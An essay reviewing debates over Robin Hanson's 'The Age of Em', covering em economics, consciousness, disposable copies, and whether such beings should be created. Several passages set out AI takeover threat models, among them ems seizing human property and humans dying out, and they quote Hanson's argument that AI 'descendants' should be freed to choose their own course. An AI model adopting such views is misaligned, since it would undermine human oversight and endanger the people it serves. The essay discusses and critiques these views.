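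Caplan is right about the printers. Somebody has to mine the metal, refine it and build the power stations, and the slowest essential step limits how fast the economy can grow. If a new chip factory takes two years to build, ems can't double their hardware every month, however fast they think. But Caplan accuses Hanson of overconfidence, and his own estimate of one in a million is extraordinarily confident. Growth has sped up enormously before, if only a few times. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate, but many growth rates lie between that and a doubling every month, including the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's own early model.

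Caplan also uses compounding against Hanson. Ems live so fast that about a hundred generations might pass in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance that at least one would do so in that year is about 40 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" for humans, and could say little about what would follow the em era, which lasts a year or two. Caplan's figure assumes that the risk never changes. If a long peace made each generation less likely to break it, the total risk would be much lower, but Hanson has no estimate of his own.

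### Roberts on prediction

Caplan thinks Hanson misapplied economics. Roberts seems to have less faith in economic predictions generally. He objected to Hanson's claim about wages by warning against following one effect and ignoring the rest.

Roberts raised similar doubts about economics in general in a February 2016 episode, according to EconTalk's summary. The economist Adam Ozimek argued that economists make erratic but steady progress by using statistics to study policies such as the minimum wage. Roberts pushed back and discussed the role of ideology and the potential for confirmation bias.

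Economists still disagree about the minimum wage after decades of data, so we should be wary of confident claims about an emulation society, for which there is no data. But the effects of the minimum wage are hard to determine partly because they are small and pull in different directions. A nearly unlimited supply of cheap workers would be a far larger shock, so its main effect on the pay of the people they replace should be easier to predict. This makes Hanson's wage forecasts more credible, but not his forecasts of what ems would believe or how they would govern themselves.

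## Would an emulation world be a good one?

According to Roberts, the 2011 conversation ended with Hanson defending the virtues of a world run by ems. Hanson recorded two main doubts that Roberts had. Neither is a moral objection, but the doubt about brains becomes one if an em could do a person's job without feeling anything.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson tries to forecast before judging. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch asked him what sort of people employers would copy, and Hanson said he was comfortable just working out the answer. Some authors might call it hell if the wrong sort of people won. Hanson thought the winners would still be "pretty human", with some human traits stronger than they are now.

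Hanson advises readers who want to judge the em era to first try to see it as its typical residents would, including "what they enjoy and what fills them with pride", and to listen to what those residents would criticise about us. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes this advice in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson accepts that readers who still reject the em world may be right to do so by their own values.

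### The case in favour

Most ems would have office jobs and spend their free time in spectacular virtual worlds. They would never go hungry or fall ill, and they could live for as long as their civilisation lasted. They would also work hard for at least half their waking hours and earn barely enough to exist. But firms would mostly copy people who like working hard, so Hanson expects most ems to be glad to be alive, and there might be trillions of them within a few years.

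The comfort is the easiest part to believe, since a virtual feast costs almost nothing. It is harder to believe that ems would be free of pain. Fitch brought up the "undo" function, which would return an em to an earlier state. Someone who got control of it could torture an em and then reset it, leaving the em with no memory of the torture. *The Age of Em* also suggests that moderate stress makes workers most productive, so employers would have a reason to keep ems under some stress.

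The great wealth of an emulation world is a weaker reason to call it good than it seems, because most of it would go to the owners of capital while the ems lived at subsistence. The case for such a world therefore depends heavily on how many ems there are, and on whether having more lives worth living makes a world better.

Suppose 8 billion humans have lives worth 100 each on some scale of wellbeing, and a trillion ems have lives worth 2 each. The humans' total is 800 billion and the ems' is 2 trillion. If we judge a world by its total wellbeing, adding the ems improves it, and so would replacing the humans with them. If we judge it by the average, adding the ems makes it worse, because the average falls from 100 to under 3. Some people think that creating a happy person doesn't benefit anyone, in which case the trillion ems don't count in favour of the em world.

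The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very good ones. Hanson would probably say that 2 is much too low for an em, because an em with a subsistence income could still enjoy its life.

Hanson does seem to go by totals. Caplan asked him to score some possible futures, and Econlib (2016) has the answers, on a scale from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best:

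| Future | Hanson's score |
|---|---|
| Humans never build any AI, and eventually die out naturally | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the em stage | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan was appalled, and wrote that if robots wiped out mankind it would be the worst thing that ever happened, and no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the future as a whole is hugely valuable. That's true, but by his scores an em world that loses every human within a year is still far better than a human world without AI. Hanson gave the em stage a 5 partly because it offers a decent chance of continuing further, so the score doesn't measure only how good ems' lives are.

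### Would ems feel anything?

All of this assumes that ems are conscious. Hanson expects them to think and feel just as we would, according to the Future of Life Institute. He told Caplan that it would be bizarre to value only creatures made of many oxygen atoms, which make up most of a human body's weight.

Baum is less sure that ems would be conscious. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, he writes that some theories trace consciousness to how parts of the brain interact, so a computer with the same interactions might also be conscious. But the science is far from settled, and he counts the chance that ems would feel nothing as a reason not to make them.

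Asking ems whether they are conscious wouldn't settle the question. An accurate emulation of a conscious person would say yes, as that person would, even if it wasn't conscious.

If ems feel nothing, humans who survive alongside them have gained some very capable machines, but if the ems replace humans, nobody is left to enjoy anything. If a world of unfeeling machines scores 0 on Hanson's scale, ems replacing humans would be better than no AI only if the chance that the ems are conscious is above about 41 per cent (2 divided by 4.9). Hanson clearly thinks the chance is higher than that, but he has no test for consciousness to offer people who disagree.

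### Can contented workers be believed?

Suppose firms scan 1,000 people, ten of whom would happily work eighteen hours a day. The firms copy those ten until there are a billion ems, and every em says in a survey that it is content. Those answers may well be true, but firms can observe only what ems do and say, so they might just as easily have picked ten people who never complain, even when they are unhappy.

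Early ems would be fairly good judges of em life, since they could compare it with their memories of being human. Later ones might be worse, because Hanson allows for limited "tweaks" to their minds. Alexander worries about employers who could give every worker the equivalent of a perfect stimulant, or control the part of the brain that produces pleasure. A worker altered this way would be sincere about loving the job, but we would learn very little from that about whether the job was good.

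This is also a problem for Hanson's advice to take the residents' point of view, because any society that selects members who like it will pass that test. Alexander points out that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, little crime and full employment. He admits that a world where everyone is happy to work all day is hard to argue against on utilitarian grounds, but he wants to defend his own values anyway, however provincial they are.

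Hanson replied to Fitch that people have been domesticating themselves for thousands of years. Farming made them more docile, and schools and large organisations now reward those who do as they're told. This makes the em workforce easier to imagine, but many people already dislike the trend.

Ems' choice to keep working would be better evidence if they could stop without losing anything, but few could afford to stop on subsistence wages.

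### Efficiency for its own sake

Danaylov (2013), in *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, accused Hanson of passing off extreme free-market politics as social science. Danaylov, who hosts a podcast on the singularity, had read a draft of the book, which suggested privatising the law and giving ems that run 1,000 times faster 1,000 times as many votes. He argued that no social science could justify these suggestions, because they raise ethical and political questions. He interviewed Hanson again after the book came out, and introduced the book as one in which efficiency prevails "at the expense of all else". He wrote that we can learn from technology and economics only how to do things, not what to want.

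Hanson usually defends himself by saying that he is describing this world, not recommending it, and a forecaster must be able to predict things he dislikes. But Hanson's own tastes influence his forecast. Baum and Alexander both noticed that ems adopt prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for decades. In *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he replies that a more competitive world should adopt better institutions as well as better machines. That's reasonable, but it relies on his own judgment of which institutions are better.

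Alexander worries about where the competition leads. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Its shareholders become banks run by other algorithms, and its customers become companies that need batteries for their trucks. Each change makes money. The whole economy could keep growing, and even spread into space, without benefiting a single person. Alexander takes this "Ascended Economy" from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, and thinks the em world is an early stage of it. He sees almost no interesting difference between the two once employers have tweaked ems to think only about their work.

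Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander was underrating work. Alexander writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, and Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress his other interests would make him more productive. Hanson argued that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and sex help people form useful relationships, so employers would want to keep most of human nature.

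This is a good answer for an em with a long career, but ems would keep these traits only as long as they were economically useful, and Hanson says he can't offer any long-term assurances. It also doesn't work for the shortest-lived ems, since a copy that exists for an hour doesn't need a break and has no time to fall in love.

### Copies that last an hour

People tire after an hour or two of work, so Hanson expects many spurs, the copies made for a single task, to last about an hour. Alexander suggests that with short-lived copies, a hospital could save a copy of a surgeon after one good night's sleep. Each day it would run that copy until it was tired, delete it and start again from the saved version, so the surgeon would never need another night's sleep. Or an em could take a holiday every day, while a thousand copies made each morning worked for 24 hours and then ended, each remembering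 a life of constant holidays.

Hanson compares ending a copy to forgetting a party, because he sees the copies and the original as one person who loses a day's memories each time. But if each copy is a separate person from the moment it starts to run, the employer with the thousand copies ends 365,000 lives a year. Both views fit the facts, and it's hard to think of an experiment that could decide between them.

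Consent helps, but the em agrees before the copying, when it can still expect to be the one who goes on holiday. The copy is bound by that agreement and might feel differently by evening. Alexander thinks this hardly matters in practice, because ems who don't mind will volunteer and outcompete the others. That explains why spurs would exist, but it doesn't show that ending them is harmless.

A kinder rule would let any copy that changed its mind retire. Hanson told Fitch that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, down to about a millionth of human speed. A copy retired at a thousandth of human speed would cost 0.1 per cent as much as one at full speed. But the em era may last only two years, which the retired copy would experience as about seventeen and a half hours. Its retirement would be worth little unless whoever came next kept it running. The cost would also build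 up. If all thousand copies chose to retire every day, then after 1,000 days the retired copies would cost as much to run as the thousand still at work. A firm that deleted its copies instead would have lower costs.

Some ems would end without volunteering. According to Danaylov, the draft he read proposed deleting ems who couldn't pay their storage fees or restoring them from an earlier backup. He asked whether this wasn't like shooting people who fail to pay their rent. The two are hard to tell apart for an em with no other copies.

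### Should humans allow it?

Baum asks whether anyone should create ems. He thinks beings so much cleverer than people would find a way to take humans' wealth, and that humans would then die out or barely survive. In his review, he says the book barely considers whether ems should be created, yet proposes subsidies to make the em era arrive sooner. He calls this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous".

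Hanson replied that he had tried not to take much of a position on the overall value of the em world, and that a section near the end of the book neutrally reviews many ways of judging it. He added that clever people have never taken all the wealth from everyone else, and that retirees today keep theirs despite being weaker than the young. He thought humans should worry more about what happens after the em era.

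The point about retirees has some merit, especially since some ems would also be retired and want the same protection. But a proposal to speed up the transition isn't neutral, whatever the rest of the book says. Anyone who pays to bring the em era forward is betting that it will be worth having, and Hanson himself says nobody knows what follows it.

Baum sees a case for holding back the research that would make uploading possible, but he doesn't call for a ban, because brain science and better scanners also help medicine and he thinks their near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks. Fitch hoped for a compromise in which ems would have to sign a contract to leave Earth after a year and a half, but Hanson said that was "just not going to work."

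### Ems as descendants

Hanson would prefer people to think of ems as their children. He asked Fitch to imagine telling farmers, just before the industrial revolution, that industrialists in cities would soon run the world. Farmers who thought of their children as farmers by nature would see only a loss, while others would send their children to the city to learn the new ways. Similarly, Hanson said, "I want my children to try and become ems."

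But a farmer's daughter who moved to the city could come home again, whereas Hanson says the first scans will probably destroy the brain. He also says that firms will soon want young people, who adapt more easily. He expects firms to ask the parents of very promising children for permission to scan them, which few of the farmers would have given.

Caplan also doubts that values change as much as the comparison requires. He writes in Econlib (2016) that Shakespeare's characters seem to him at least as credible as modern ones, and that human nature looks largely constant. If so, our ancestors' experience is a poor guide to living with descendants who are really different.

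Hanson applied the idea to AI in general before the book came out. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he took a warning that AI might destroy what humans value and replaced "AI" with "descendant". He argued that it doesn't matter much whether our descendants are machines or "biological meat", and that parents have always worried that their children's values would differ from theirs. He went further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), urging people to free their artificial descendants to choose what they will become. On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes and disputes a passage in which he says that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them for being strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

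The comparison is much weaker here. An em starts with a particular person's memories and character, while an AI trained on human writing inherits a great deal of culture but no one person's memories or character. What natural selection favours also isn't a guide to what is right. It doesn't favour adopting a stranger's child, but few people think adoption is a mistake.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reads Hanson as accusing people who fear AIs of prejudice. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, or to fill the future with things of no value. Hanson thinks these expectations are wrong, so he concludes that only partiality towards our own kind can explain the fear. As Carlsmith says, the argument depends on whether those expectations are wrong, and calling AIs our children doesn't help to answer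 that.

Hanson has debated this with Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI. Lantz writes in *Tales from the Drift Wars* that Grace suggested people have a core of lasting values, such as happiness, while an AI could value anything. Hanson replied that the ancients didn't care much about happiness, and that humans are highly plastic. He may be right about the ancients, but all humans need food, company and care as children, and these shared needs limit how much their values can vary in a way that need not apply to an AI.

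### Roberts on work and AI

Roberts, now president of Shalem College in Jerusalem, discussed AI and jobs with Tyler Cowen on EconTalk in February 2026 (transcript in Hoover Institution, 2026). Cowen argued that if AI produces more goods and services, it is hard to see how most people could end up worse off. Roberts's one disagreement was that people care about more than goods and services. Many of them find meaning in work, and he was "a little worried about a lot of leisure". He was still fairly hopeful, if people had interesting careers and a chance to improve themselves.

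He also doubted that AI would be good at governing, because governing is about trade-offs and "you don't optimize governance".

Roberts wasn't talking about ems, but humans in Hanson's scenario would have the goods and services and almost none of the work. The ems would have more work than they could want. Some would have long careers in which to improve, though a spur would have only an hour.
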